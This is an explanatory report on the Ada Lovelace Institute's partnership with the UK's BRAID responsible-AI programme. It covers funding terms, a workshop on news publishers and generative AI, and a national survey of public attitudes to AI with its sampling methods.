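# The Ada Lovelace Institute's partnership with BRAID, the UK's arts and humanities programme on responsible AI

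## The two organisations and the terms of their partnership

Bridging Responsible AI Divides, or BRAID, is a UK research programme that brings the arts and humanities into work on how people should build, use and govern artificial intelligence. The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), part of the public funding body UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), funds the programme, and Ewa Luger and Shannon Vallor, professors at the University of Edinburgh, direct it. The Ada Lovelace Institute ("the Institute") is an independent research institute in London that studies how data and AI affect people and society. The Institute became the programme's partner before the programme had directors or its present name.

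### From a funding call to BRAID

In May 2022 AHRC invited academics to apply to direct a new programme, then called "Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem". By "ecosystem" it meant everyone who researches, develops, works with or uses AI. AHRC offered £3.5 million over three years for a director who would work on the programme at least three days a week, according to UKRI's *Becoming the programme director for Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem*. It set aside a separate budget for about 20 research fellowships and about five "demonstrators", projects that would put ethics researchers inside technical teams. The total was £8.5 million, according to UKRI's *£8.5 million programme to transform AI ethics and regulation*.

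After hearing from four focus groups in January and February 2022, AHRC moved away from the idea of a single research centre and let two people share the director's post, according to its *Equality Impact Assessment* (2022). Vallor and Luger were appointed to share it. Vallor is a philosopher who holds a chair in the ethics of data and AI, and Luger is professor of human-data interaction in Edinburgh's School of Design, according to Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Edinburgh Professors to lead multidisciplinary AHRC Programme on AI*.

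UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)* gives the programme four aims. The directors are to learn from the first wave of responsible AI work what is preventing the field from maturing, and to bring the arts and humanities to the centre of the field. They are also to encourage public conversation about what people want from AI, beyond the harms they want to avoid. Finally, they are to spread knowledge of responsible AI around the UK and show its value in particular places, through policy work, fellowships and demonstrators.

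BRAID funds researchers elsewhere through competitions. AHRC first spent £2.2 million on ten scoping projects, which took six months from February 2024 to work out what responsible AI would mean in areas such as education, policing and the creative industries. The fellowships pair a researcher with an organisation outside academia, and UKRI counted 25 awards by October 2026, a few more than planned in 2022. The demonstrators, three-year projects that each test an intervention in a real setting, started in January 2025. Seven UK–US collaborations also began that year, and BRAID showed seven commissioned artworks in Edinburgh that August. In September 2026, BRAID's *Open Opportunities* advertised a further £620,000 for fellowships, up to £220,000 for AI that makes the Edinburgh festivals more accessible to D/deaf audiences, and seven more creative commissions.

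Official descriptions of BRAID disagree about how long the programme lasts, mainly because it was extended. The original three-year term matched the government's spending review period, according to AHRC's *Becoming the programme director for Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem* (2022), a set of answers to applicants' questions. AHRC left open a longer run if a later review funded it. By May 2024 BRAID was a six-year programme worth £15.9 million, nearly double its original budget, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Research initiative to build collaborative and creative AI futures*. The description of BRAID as "three-year" on the Edinburgh College of Art's website appears to predate the extension.

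Sources differ on the programme's end date. *Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID)*, from Design Informatics, Luger's research institute at Edinburgh, gives the programme's dates as 1 November 2022 to 30 November 2028. UKRI's entry, updated on 26 October 2026, gives October 2022 to May 2029, but still calls the programme "six-year" although that span is more than six and a half years. May 2029 is the most recent official date and probably the one to use. The difference could be due to a second, short extension or to a later closing date for the last of the grants.

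### What "responsible AI" means

The term "responsible AI" in BRAID's name has no settled meaning, and AHRC knew this when it funded the programme. When an applicant asked in 2022 what the council considered responsible AI to be, AHRC replied that it had not attempted a definition, and that what is acceptable in finance may not be acceptable in healthcare. UKRI now has a working definition, which is to develop and use AI in ways that address ethical concerns and keep the risk of bad consequences low. This is so broad that hardly any company would reject it.

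UKRI's *BRAID Scoping to Embed Responsible AI in Context*, the 2023 call for the scoping projects, openly describes the meaning of "responsible AI" as "contested and unclear" beyond general appeals to principles like transparency or justice. It proposes studying one setting at a time, such as a hospital, a bank or a classroom. Luger and Vallor interpret the term more politically. In the article that introduced BRAID in 2023, which a heritage body reposted as IHBC's *How the arts and humanities are crucial to responsible AI*, they treat AI as a form of social power, and "responsible AI" as a name for the many different demands that this power be legitimate. On that view, a system could pass every technical test and still fail if the people subject to it could not hold anyone to account. BRAID's *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (2025) gives a history of the dispute, mapping the groups involved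 and the meanings of "responsibility" they have argued over.

### The Institute

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set up the Institute in 2018 with eight other bodies, including the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society, the Wellcome Trust and the trade association techUK. The Foundation counts the Institute among its "semi-autonomous bodies", which are legally part of the Foundation but have their own governing structures. It renewed the Institute's funding in 2021 (Nuffield Foundation, *Annual report 2021*, 2022) and also helps with finance, administration and human resources. The Institute had 24 staff, with backgrounds ranging from law and philosophy to software engineering, when it wrote a short briefing for prospective BRAID directors (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2022).

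The Ada Lovelace Institute's mission is to make data and AI work for people and society. Its *Strategy 2025–28* sets out three ways to do this: convening people with different views, building evidence on social effects, and influencing policy and practice. The Institute argues that nobody has enough evidence on whether AI systems work as intended in the places that use them, so governments and public services rely on what the industry tells them. It also argues that regulation, trade unions and elected politicians, the usual means by which the public steers technology, are not protecting people well enough. It reasons that an outside body can change some decisions by collecting the missing evidence, including evidence of what the public wants, and presenting it to decision-makers. The Institute cites the governance of biometrics, Covid-19 contact tracing and the EU's AI Act as examples of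 its influence, though this is its own account.

The Institute has four objectives for the three years of the strategy: to study what "AI in the public interest" could mean to different communities, how public services adopt AI, what gives companies and others a reason to manage AI's risks, and what imbalances of power underlie these issues. The strategy also stresses the Institute's independence from government and the technology industry. BRAID's money is public, but it comes through a research council and a university, and the Foundation is still the Institute's core funder.

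### Why AHRC put them together

AHRC wanted the director to bring "academic rigor and authority" and the Institute to bring its links with the groups that have a stake in AI. On being appointed, Luger described the university side's difficulty: good practice in responsible AI already existed, but it rarely reached industry and policy, where the changes happen. The Institute had a policy team and regularly answered government consultations. In their 2023 article, the directors said they planned to work with the Institute's policy experts to communicate research to people who could use it, and to build on its research into public attitudes when studying why AI is so hard to hold to account.

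The partnership offered the Institute a way to pursue one of its goals for 2021 to 2024, to "create space for diverse scholarship". An organisation of two dozen people could not do much of that by hiring, but through AHRC it could help decide which questions researchers across the country would be funded to study. In its briefing, the Institute credited the relationship with letting it shape how the council supported the whole field of AI ethics.

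The Institute had advised AHRC on funding AI ethics since 2019. The main product of their relationship was JUST AI, a research network based at the London School of Economics, which the two co-funded as a pilot from 2020 to 2022, with a fellowship scheme attached. AHRC also paid for three of the Institute's own projects: one on recommendation systems with the BBC, one on AI and genomics with the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, and one on research ethics with Exeter University and the Alan Turing Institute. Both bodies present this work as the groundwork for the 2022 programme, and the similarities support that account, since BRAID also has fellowships, a network of researchers and the involvement of the BBC.

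### The terms

AHRC chose the Ada Lovelace Institute as a partner before it chose the programme's directors. The Institute's *Programme Director for Enabling a responsible AI ecosystem* (2022) announced on 25 May that AHRC had selected the Institute as "Collaborating Partner", while the competition for director was still open. AHRC's *How to engage with the Ada Lovelace Institute regarding proposals* (2022) sets out the procedure for applicants. Each applicant sent in a short expression of interest by 15 June. AHRC checked that the applicant was eligible and passed the form to the Institute, which arranged a meeting and then decided whether to write a letter of support. Only applicants with a letter could submit a full proposal, which was due by 26 July and had to explain how the team would manage the partnership and how its plans related to the Institute's strategy. Someone from the Institute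 sat on the panel that judged the proposals, and one of the panel's criteria was how well each proposal used the opportunities the Institute offered.

The Institute had a say in who its partner would be both before and after applications were submitted. It had also spent three years advising AHRC on how to spend money in this field, and was now named as a recipient of some of that money. AHRC was open about the arrangement, which it justified by the Institute's "unique, independent position", and there were some checks. AHRC expected the Institute to support several applicants, and told applicants they did not have to follow the Institute's strategy, though the Institute would look for "a degree of alignment". The panel also drew on academics, industry, charities and government. Even with these checks, the Institute had a much stronger position than an outside partner on a research grant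 normally has.

The terms gave the Institute a broad role, including "a strategic decision-making role" alongside the director. UKRI listed its tasks as helping to set the programme's themes and sectors, helping to shape later funding calls, creating chances to influence policy, and defining and delivering "ecosystem support". The Institute expected ecosystem support, the vaguest of these tasks, to be its main contribution. Its examples of what it might do, depending on the director's vision and its own capacity, included public events, a working group on an urgent policy question, a response to a government consultation and a survey of public attitudes. The journalism workshop that the two bodies held in November 2024 and the national survey that BRAID supported are both activities of this kind. A delivery plan, due within three months of the start, was to settle the programme's actual work,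 but the public descriptions of BRAID do not show how the plan divided that work.

AHRC required the director's grant to include at least £288,000 a year for the Institute, or £864,000 over three years, just under a quarter of the £3.5 million. The council normally covers 80% of a project's costs and the university covers the rest, but AHRC classed the Institute's share as an "exception", which it pays in full. It expected exceptions to cover all the university's external spending and to make up around 30% of the grant, or about £1.05 million. The Institute's guaranteed minimum would take more than four-fifths of that amount. These are planned sums. The published accounts of the programme do not show what Edinburgh has actually paid the Institute, or whether the same annual minimum continued after the extension from three years to six.

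It is unclear whether any of the Institute's staff are investigators, the named researchers responsible for a grant. AHRC told applicants to include the Institute as a "project partner", a status for organisations, and said separately that they could add co-investigators from civil society. This guaranteed the Institute a place in the programme but did not guarantee that any of its staff would be investigators. The directors' 2023 article gives the co-investigators' fields (machine learning, law, the creative arts, social sciences and journalism) but not their names. Design Informatics lists four people on BRAID, none of them from the Institute, but the list also omits Vallor, so it is weak evidence that no Institute staff are investigators. Octavia Field Reid, an associate director at the Institute, is a co-investigator on Public Voices in AI, a separate UKRI-funded project, according to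 her Institute profile. BRAID's *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* gives the grant number as AH/X007146/1.

### Where the BBC fits

The Institute and the BBC did not start as equal partners, though later descriptions usually present them that way. In 2022 AHRC expected the Institute to be the only outside partner, but it let applicants bring partners they already had, and the BBC presumably came in with the Edinburgh bid. The 2023 scoping call named only the Institute as "collaborating partner". In an article that year, the directors wrote that they would deliver BRAID "in partnership with" the Institute and "with the help of researchers from the BBC". By May 2024 the University of Edinburgh was describing both as partners, and UKRI does the same today, specifying the BBC's research and development department.

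*Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID)*, a Mapping the Arts and Humanities directory entry last changed in February 2026, still partly follows the older ranking, listing the Institute under "Partner Infrastructures" and the BBC under "Additional Partnerships". That may only reflect the directory's categories, since a broadcaster is not a research institute. The change in wording probably reflects a growing role for the BBC, and is not evidence that the Institute's role shrank. "Collaborating partner" remains the accurate term for the Institute's formal role. The Institute was in place before Luger and Vallor, but the University of Edinburgh leads the programme.

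BRAID still named the Institute as a partner in September 2026, but other organisations had the specific roles in that autumn's funding calls. The National Lottery Heritage Fund and the visual effects company Framestore each set a challenge for the fellowships, and the Edinburgh Festivals and the charity Deaf Action joined the information session for the accessibility competition.

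## The joint workshop on journalism and generative AI

The partnership's clearest joint product is a workshop on AI companies' use of news as data. BRAID and the Institute held it in November 2024 and published a 22-page report, *Journalism and generative AI*, in February 2025. The report acknowledges funding from BRAID's AHRC grant.

Both organisations contributed authors. Bronwyn Jones, listed first, leads BRAID's work on public media and democracy. According to her University of Edinburgh profile, she is also a research lead at a centre for responsible innovation within the BBC's research and development department. Andrew Strait, listed second, was an associate director at the Institute, but had left by the time of the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2025* (2025). Jones's profile lists three more authors, B.-Á. Parnell, A. Horzyk and J. Perez, without their employers. The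 order of the names is weak evidence that BRAID led the writing. Jones's BBC post is also relevant because the BBC is a news publisher with its own interest in how AI companies treat news.

### The participants and the questions

The organisers heard from major news publishers, experts in AI and language processing, lawyers, legal scholars and copyright specialists. They asked the participants about the current situation with news as data for AI models, what concerns it raises for publishers and society, and what safeguards could support publishers and "the sustainable provision of a plurality of public interest news".

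The list of participants fits the last question poorly. Plurality depends heavily on small and local outlets, but the only publishers on the list are major ones. The list also includes no AI companies, although some of the AI experts may have worked for one.

The workshop ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear at a meeting but not reveal who said it or who else was there. The rule suits this subject because licensing contracts are usually confidential, and a publisher that is suing an AI company, or negotiating with one, has good reason to say little in public. But it also means a reader of the report cannot tell whether a complaint about unfair deals came from a publisher in the middle of a lawsuit or from a lawyer with no stake in it. A closed workshop can establish which problems well-informed people take seriously and why, but not how common those problems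 are or how many publishers would support a given remedy.

*Journalism Zero* (2025), from Columbia University's Tow Center, is a useful comparison. It draws on interviews with 34 people in the US and Europe, who spoke between May and October 2024 and were promised anonymity. It too does not claim that its findings generalise, but it gives the make-up of the group (24 from news organisations, two from AI companies) and attaches a rough job description to many quotations, so a reader can at least guess at the speaker's interests.

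The summary published with the workshop report lists the three questions but not the answers. Other researchers have studied the same questions, both before and after the workshop, and their evidence is the best available way to check the concerns that prompted it.

### What happens to one article

Suppose a regional newspaper in England reports that the council plans to close a swimming pool, and an AI company's crawler, a program that visits websites automatically, copies the page. This copying, known as scraping, raises the issue of permission, because copying a whole article normally requires the copyright owner's consent.

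A text and data mining exception removes that requirement for computer analysis. The UK's exception, section 29A of its copyright act, covers only non-commercial research by someone who already has lawful access to the work. The EU's 2019 copyright directive goes further. Article 3 covers research organisations, and article 4 lets anyone, including companies, mine a work unless the owner has reserved the right. In the US, AI companies argue that their copying is "fair use". The same copying may therefore be lawful in one country but not in another.

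The newspaper can ask crawlers to stay away or try to block them, with mixed results. Lucky Gunasekara, chief executive of the company Miso, said at the University of Oxford's *Second AI and Creativity Workshop* that more than 16,000 crawlers were scraping news, academic and media sites every day, and that some imitated human readers to get past the blocks. Crawlers also cost money to serve. A 2026 research review by Colom, Murray and Poblet found that smaller organisations have the most difficulty handling the load on their websites.

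The next stage is training, in which the developer adds the article to an enormous collection of text and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts each next piece of text well. The finished model doesn't store the article as a document, though models can sometimes reproduce passages they were trained on. Attribution is mostly lost at this stage, because nothing in the model reliably connects a fact about the pool with the newspaper that reported it. Accuracy also suffers if the council changes its mind after training ends, because the model's information is then out of date.

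The newspaper also has little power to demand payment when its articles are used to train AI. The Tow Center reports that the New York Times found its own articles made up 1.2% of a reconstruction of the training data for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The Times is one of the world's largest newspapers, so a regional paper's share would be minute. Enders Analysis' *AI, press and licensing* (2024) argues more generally that any single publisher adds very little to training, and that Wikipedia is a free substitute for much factual content.

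With grounding, by contrast, when a resident asks a chatbot whether the pool is closing, the system searches the web, retrieves the article and gives its text to the model, which uses it to write an answer. The system has a record of which article it used, so it can name the newspaper and link to it. The newspaper is also in a stronger bargaining position, because Wikipedia is unlikely to cover last night's council meeting. Enders Analysis judged that publishers' bargaining power is greatest for up-to-date material of this kind. In *Value of Journalism to AI*, Radsch urges publishers to work out what their journalism is worth at each stage, from building a model to answering live searches, before they negotiate.

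Retrieving an article to answer a question is a separate use from training on it, so it raises the question of permission again. When the UK government proposed a new exception for AI training in December 2024, it was unclear how the rules would apply to live retrieval, according to Enders Analysis' *AI product evolution*. Grounding an answer in an article also does not guarantee accuracy. The model can garble the article or credit the wrong site, and Colom and colleagues found that AI systems make both kinds of error.

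Finally, the resident reads the answer and closes the chatbot. The newspaper paid a reporter to cover the meeting, but gets no advertising view or chance to sell a subscription. TollBit, a marketplace that connects publishers with AI firms, calculated in February 2025 that AI search sent 95.7% less traffic to websites than ordinary Google search. TollBit profits if publishers charge for access, so its figure needs some caution, but independent evidence is consistent with it. In a survey described in the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies, publishers have been picking one of two options*, only a third of users said they consistently click through to the sources of AI search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never do.

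At a UK industry event in 2026, the search consultant Steve Wilson-Beales warned against assuming that all news faces a future without clicks, according to *6 things we learned at Source Code about AI*. The damage is uneven because Google's AI summaries cover some subjects, such as health, far more than others.

This last step worries many publishers most. In a University of Technology Sydney study (UTS, 2025), Australian newsrooms said their most pressing concern was losing traffic and editorial control as AI companies take over distribution, ahead of threats to journalistic integrity or jobs. *Generative AI & Journalism* (Galanos and Jones, 2024), a separate study for the UK's culture department, drew on interviews and a survey of experts and concluded that generative AI was amplifying problems the industry already had, including its weak business model. Jones also led the workshop report,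 so the two projects are not independent.

### Lawsuits, deals and the publishers with neither

The workshop's organisers said the news industry had responded to generative AI partly with lawsuits and partly with licensing agreements, in which a publisher lets an AI company use its articles in return for money or other benefits. Some publishers have since done both. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 and later licensed its content to Amazon. News Corp has a $250 million deal with OpenAI and has sued Perplexity, an AI search company. Both examples appear in the *Media Capture Report* (2026) by MediaJustice, a US campaign group. In 2024, Enders Analysis described litigation as a threat that publishers can use when talks stall, and these cases fit that description better than a division between publishers that sue and publishers that license.

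Estimates of how many publishers have deals vary widely. MediaJustice claims that nearly every major US publisher has at least one. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, a scholar of the news business, cites a count of about 50 agreements worldwide and compares it with the more than 3,000 companies in one international publishers' association, a share below 2%. Both could be roughly right, since the first estimate covers the largest companies in one rich country and the second includes medium-sized publishers everywhere. Nielsen's percentage is also rough, because one agreement can cover a group with many titles. On either estimate, most publishers have no deal. The Tow Center found the same in 2025, when several dozen publishers had agreements and most of the rest were watching "from the sidelines".

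Taking part in negotiations may not be worth much to a small publisher anyway. MyData (2025), an organisation that campaigns for people's control over data, points out that an AI company can usually find similar material elsewhere, or take the publisher's work and accept a manageable legal risk, while a publisher that refuses a deal may get nothing. In The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism*, the analyst Ulrike Langer described a market that by 2026 had two clearly separate tiers. Serious money was going to the global news agencies and News Corp for structured news feeds. She put everyone else in the lower tier, which is where the swimming pool story comes from.

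A House of Lords committee warned in *The future of news* that a few large publishers could come to depend on a handful of AI firms, while smaller outlets without deals struggle to earn money or reach readers. MediaJustice adds that such deals tie a newsroom's income to the growth of an industry it is supposed to cover critically. These warnings about incentives are plausible, but they are not evidence that a deal has changed any outlet's coverage.

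AI systems do not necessarily use a large publisher's work. *Revealed*, by the UK think tank IPPR, reports that ChatGPT drew more on GB News, Al Jazeera and Marie Claire than on the BBC. This complicates Colom and colleagues' finding that AI systems favour large national media over local and more diverse sources, though it does not suggest that local papers are doing well.

### Safeguards and the objections to them

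The most disputed proposal is a wider text and data mining exception with an opt-out, like the EU's article 4. AI companies could train on any work they can lawfully access unless its owner has reserved the right. Its appeal is that developers would know what they may legally use and publishers could still refuse.

Nine BRAID researchers answered the government's consultation on AI and copyright in February 2025, writing as individuals and not for BRAID or its partners. *BRAID Researchers’ Response to the UK AI & Copyright Consultation* (Bryan-Kinns, Bunz, Collett and colleagues, 2025) raises several practical objections to an opt-out. A copyright owner who reserves rights on one website cannot stop a company from using a copy on another, which is a serious weakness for news, since other sites copy it constantly. A company may also have trained its model before the owner opts out. Owners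 have to do the work of opting out, and those with few resources may not know they need to. The researchers also note that it is still unclear how the EU's opt-out works in practice.

Clementine Collett, one of the nine, prefers an opt-in system that requires permission before any use, supported by audits and perhaps royalties. Nick Bryan-Kinns expects this to be technically simpler than an opt-out. The News Media Association's *AI & Copyright* takes a similar position for UK publishers, asking the government to rule out new exceptions and treat licensing as the default.

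Requiring developers to get permission does not by itself give a newspaper bargaining power. If the newspaper's archive adds almost nothing to a model, the developer can decline to buy it. The developer can also train in a country with looser rules, and the Tow Center reported that Google and OpenAI were lobbying for such rules in the US. An opt-in would probably help news agencies and national papers much more than the paper with the pool story.

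Another of the researchers, Caterina Moruzzi, wants owners to have finer control. Most existing tools only let them allow or refuse training, but a publisher might want search engines to find an article while keeping it out of training data. Finer control suits news well because training and grounding differ so much in value to a publisher. Moruzzi herself objects that more options also mean more work for the people choosing. Control is also worth little if refusing is too expensive. Owen Meredith, who runs the News Media Association, accuses Google of using its dominance to force publishers to supply its chatbots for free.

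Transparency has the widest support. The publishers want to see how, where and when AI companies use their work, and the experts in Galanos and Jones's study also wanted companies to disclose more. Collett expects some companies to resist by claiming that details of their training data are their own intellectual property. Disclosure would also need to be enforced. Kate Miltner, another of the nine, notes that companies do not always honour or even acknowledge requests to remove material, even when the law requires it.

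Publishers could also negotiate together, which would address their weak bargaining position more directly than a change in copyright law would. MyData argues that AI companies can "divide and conquer" publishers who negotiate alone. In the UK, the BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, Sky and The Times have formed a coalition called SPUR to agree shared standards and fair payment. All five are large, and News Corp, which owns The Times, already has its own deal with OpenAI. It is unclear whether SPUR's terms would extend to a regional paper, or hold once a member receives a good private offer.

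Even a fair licence is negotiated without the people in the news. For example, a lifeguard who agreed to a newspaper interview about losing a job at the pool has no say in how the interview is licensed afterwards. Bouché and Steketee (2026) examine these deals in *Journalism as Data* under EU data protection law, which makes special allowances for journalism because reporters can't always ask people before writing about them. It is uncertain how far those allowances apply when a publisher licenses its articles to an AI company.

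## The national survey of public attitudes to AI

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, ran a national survey called "How do people feel about AI?" in 2022 and 2024. BRAID supported the Ada Lovelace Institute's work on the 2024 survey.

### Who ran it and who paid

The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute paid for the 2022 survey with a grant from the Turing Institute and AHRC, according to their report *How do people feel about AI?* BRAID, which was just starting, does not appear in the acknowledgements.

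The 2024 survey was formally part of Public Voices in AI, a year-long project to get researchers, developers and policymakers to take account of public opinion. The project's partners were the two institutes, University College London, the consultancy Elgon Social Research and the Digital Good Network at the University of Sheffield. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Responsible AI UK, another publicly funded programme, paid for it. The project also had a public panel. Connected by Data's *AI Funders Conference* (2026) describes six members of the public who advised an £850,000 research programme, apparently this one, and influenced its survey designs and grant decisions.

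BRAID's role is less clear. *How do people feel about AI?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's report on the second survey, credits BRAID in its acknowledgements with "support" for the Institute's work on the survey and on a related set of public workshops. It does not give a sum or explain what the support consisted of. The acknowledgements do cite BRAID's main AHRC grant, part of which AHRC had reserved for the Institute, so the most likely explanation is that the Institute spent some of its share on the survey.

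All four authors work for the Ada Lovelace Institute or the Alan Turing Institute. The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), places the survey within Public Voices in AI and does not mention BRAID. It is fair to say that BRAID supported the survey, but not that the survey was BRAID's own.

### How the survey worked

NatCen, a social research organisation, did the fieldwork between 25 October and 24 November 2024. It invited 5,650 members of its standing panel, and 3,513 took part, 222 of them by telephone. The 62% response rate is high, but everyone invited had already agreed to join a survey panel. NatCen recruits the panel from people who took part in earlier random-sample studies, according to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, so the panel excludes people who never answer surveys.

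The researchers asked about eight specific uses of AI, because "AI" means too many things for a general question to be informative. Six were repeats from 2022: police facial recognition, driverless cars, robotic care assistants, and systems that assess cancer risk, loan risk and eligibility for welfare benefits. The two new ones were mental health chatbots and large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT. In 2022 the researchers covered 17 uses but asked each person about only nine. Modhvadia explained in *How do people feel about AI?*, a set of slides comparing the two surveys, that this left even fewer people from small groups answering each question. In 2024 everyone answered every question.

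The researchers also oversampled some groups, deliberately interviewing more of their members than a random draw would produce. The final sample included 1,319 people on low incomes, 962 with low digital skills, 433 Asian or Asian British people and 198 Black or Black British people. The 2022 survey had only 90 Black respondents, too few to report separately.

Oversampling distorts the national figures unless the researchers correct for it. Suppose a tenth of the country belongs to some group, and 60% of that group worries about a technology, compared with 40% of everyone else. The national figure is then 42%, but a survey of 300 people from the group and 700 others would produce 46% without any correction. Weighting restores the 42% by counting each member of the group as a third of a person and everyone else as about 1.29 people. It also makes the national estimate less precise, about as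 precise as one from 840 interviews without oversampling. The actual weights are more complicated, since they also allow for age, sex and other characteristics, and for people who did not respond.

The researchers wanted 380 Black respondents, but the panel had only 353 Black members, and weighting cannot add people who are not on the panel. The researchers invited all 353, and 198 replied. The panel's provider was the best of the nine the Institute had considered. The Institute also thinks the survey under-represents people with few digital skills, because the panel had little information that would help find them.

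### What people said

People gave separate answers on how beneficial and how concerning they found each use. The table shows the six uses for which the Ada Lovelace Institute discusses all three figures in its text.

| Use of AI | Had heard of it | See it as beneficial | Are concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | 90% | 91% | 39% |
| LLMs such as ChatGPT | 61% | 63% | 47% |
| Robotic care assistants | 24% | 55% | 58% |
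| Assessing welfare eligibility | 18% | 47% | 59% |
| Mental health chatbots | 25% | 36% | 63% |
| Driverless cars | 93% | 45% | 75% |

The researchers calculated a "net benefit" score for each technology by subtracting each person's level of concern from their level of perceived benefit and averaging the results. If the four possible answers run from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("very"), someone who finds driverless cars somewhat beneficial (2) and very concerning (3) scores −1. Cancer risk assessment had the highest average, at 1.34, followed by facial recognition at 1.17. LLMs scored 0.38 and mental health chatbots −0.56. The score is useful for ranking, but it doesn't distinguish people with no strong feelings from people who see both great benefits and great dangers, since both groups score zero.

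The result the Institute publicised most was that 72% of people said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2022. Next came procedures for appealing against AI decisions (65%) and information about how AI had reached a decision (61%). People could pick as many options as they liked from a list. NatCen summarises the result as 72% who "support laws regulating AI use", which is a slightly different claim. People could tick "laws" without giving anything up, and the question did not mention drawbacks such as slower or more expensive services. This weakness affects both years, so the rise of ten points is more informative than the level.

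Police facial recognition concerned 39% of respondents overall, compared with 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents. The survey included 198 Black and 433 Asian respondents, giving margins of error of at least 7 and 5 points. Both groups are clearly more concerned than the public as a whole, but the gap between them is too small to show that Black people are more concerned than Asian people. The two groups were not more negative about AI in general, as 80% of each saw LLMs as beneficial, compared with 63% of the public.

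Income mattered more consistently. People on low incomes had lower net benefit scores for most of the technologies, even after the researchers allowed for age, education, ethnicity and digital skills. Modhvadia's slides describe people on low incomes as more concerned about every technology in the survey, but the full results show they were less concerned than average about LLMs (42% against 47%).

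Two-thirds of people (67%) said they had encountered at least one kind of AI-generated harm online at least a few times. The most common were false information (61%), financial fraud (58%) and deepfakes (58%), which are realistic fake images or videos. These figures are the weakest in the survey because the researchers asked about harms that "may have been" AI-generated, and for each type at least a fifth of people were unsure whether AI was involved. People can easily blame AI for an ordinary scam and may not notice a convincing deepfake, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The figures also include people who saw a deepfake but were not harmed by it. The finding that 85% of people aged 18 to 24 had come across deepfakes needs particular care, since the survey had only 73 respondents of that age.

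### Has concern really risen?

The largest change since 2022 was in concern about using AI to assess eligibility for benefits, which rose from 44% to 59%. Some of this change could be sampling error, meaning chance differences in who was sampled each year. The likely size of that error depends on how many people answered the welfare questions. In 2022, only 2,015 of the 4,010 people interviewed did, because of the split design. In 2024, all 3,513 did.

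The standard error of the difference between two percentages is √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂), which here is √(0.44×0.56/2,015 + 0.59×0.41/3,513), or about 1.4 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 2.7 points on the 15-point rise. Using all 4,010 people from 2022 would wrongly shrink the margin to 2.2. The formula assumes simple random samples, and weighting makes the real margin wider. But even if weighting doubled the variance, the margin would be 3.8 points, and the rise would still be at least 11.

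The rise in concern about driverless cars, from 72% to 75%, is less certain. The same calculation gives a margin of 2.4 points before allowing for weighting, and probably around 3 after. This may be why the two organisations describe the trend differently. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that concern rose for all six repeated uses, while NatCen counts five and leaves out driverless cars.

Besides sampling error, differences between the two surveys could produce a false change. The first survey left out Northern Ireland, which has about 3% of the UK's population. Adding it would raise the national figure by less than two points, even if everyone there were concerned about welfare AI. The change of panel matters more. The 2022 respondents came from a panel run by another company, Kantar, and two panels can differ in ways that weighting does not correct. In 2022 people were also asked about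 things like robot vacuum cleaners and phone unlocking, and a list without these may put people in a more serious mood. The Ada Lovelace Institute treats the comparisons as "indicative of trends", not as conclusive evidence. These differences could account for part of the 15-point rise, but probably not all of it.

The nature of this concern is less clear. Only 18% of people had heard of AI in welfare assessments before the survey, so most of the 59% who were concerned were reacting to a short description they had just read. Their concern may be sensible, but it is a first reaction and could change with more information. Worry about personal data did grow, with a third of people choosing the security of their information as a concern about welfare AI in 2024, up from 19% in 2022.

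### Later analysis and polling

In July 2025 NatCen published an analysis of attitudes to AI by political orientation, in collaboration with the two institutes. It did not name BRAID as a collaborator. About seven in ten people said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, and NatCen found this view widely held across the political spectrum. Similar shares of people on the left (52%) and right (50%) saw faster access to support as a key benefit of mental health chatbots. The analysis probably uses data from the 2024 survey, because the figures are so close. If so, it adds detail to the 72% result but does not independently confirm it.

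The Institute released new polling in December 2025, and the press coverage does not credit BRAID with this either. According to the trade site TechRound, 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. mr-branding's *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025) repeats a headline with the other widely reported figure. The 89% is not directly comparable with the earlier 72% because the questions are different. The closest match in the 2024 survey is the 88% who thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of a harmful AI product. By that comparison, opinion had barely changed.

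### "Making good": what discussion adds

BRAID also supported the Institute's other contribution to Public Voices in AI, a study of what 47 people in Belfast, Brixton in south London, and Southampton mean by "public good" and how AI fits with it. *Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025) cites the same BRAID grant as the survey report, again without stating the amount, and credits the same main funders.

The Institute hired two local people in each place as "community researchers", who helped to design the study, recruit participants and interpret the results. They looked for people whom research often misses. A third of the participants said they had experienced poverty, and about a quarter had a disability. Each group met in late November 2024 to discuss what "good" meant to them, before anyone explained AI. All three groups then took part in three online sessions about how AI works, who controls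 it and how governments might regulate it. They met again in mid-December to discuss the two subjects together, and the Institute tested its conclusions on them in March 2025.

The participants saw public good as a moral matter of fairness, community and decent services. They accepted that AI was important to the economy, but did not believe that starting from a technical solution would fix social problems. The Institute's researchers condensed the discussions into four expectations:

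- AI should be fair and support people's abilities.
- It should serve human relationships and communities.
- It should tackle big problems such as disease and climate change, with future generations in mind.
- Organisations should use it only where it is necessary and works.

These are broad enough that few people would object to them. The researchers chose the wording themselves because the three groups' statements were too different to merge directly.

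In the survey, 38% of people chose enhanced creativity as a benefit of LLMs, but a single national percentage averages over disagreements between groups. The Brixton group, for whom art was part of what held a mixed community together, decided that AI should not make art at all. Several artists and musicians in Southampton were already using AI, and neurodivergent participants in Belfast valued it as a way to express their ideas.

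In discussion, some participants favoured AI because doctors or emergency call handlers had let them down. A survey would count them as people who see AI as beneficial, even though their view is partly a response to the state of the health service.

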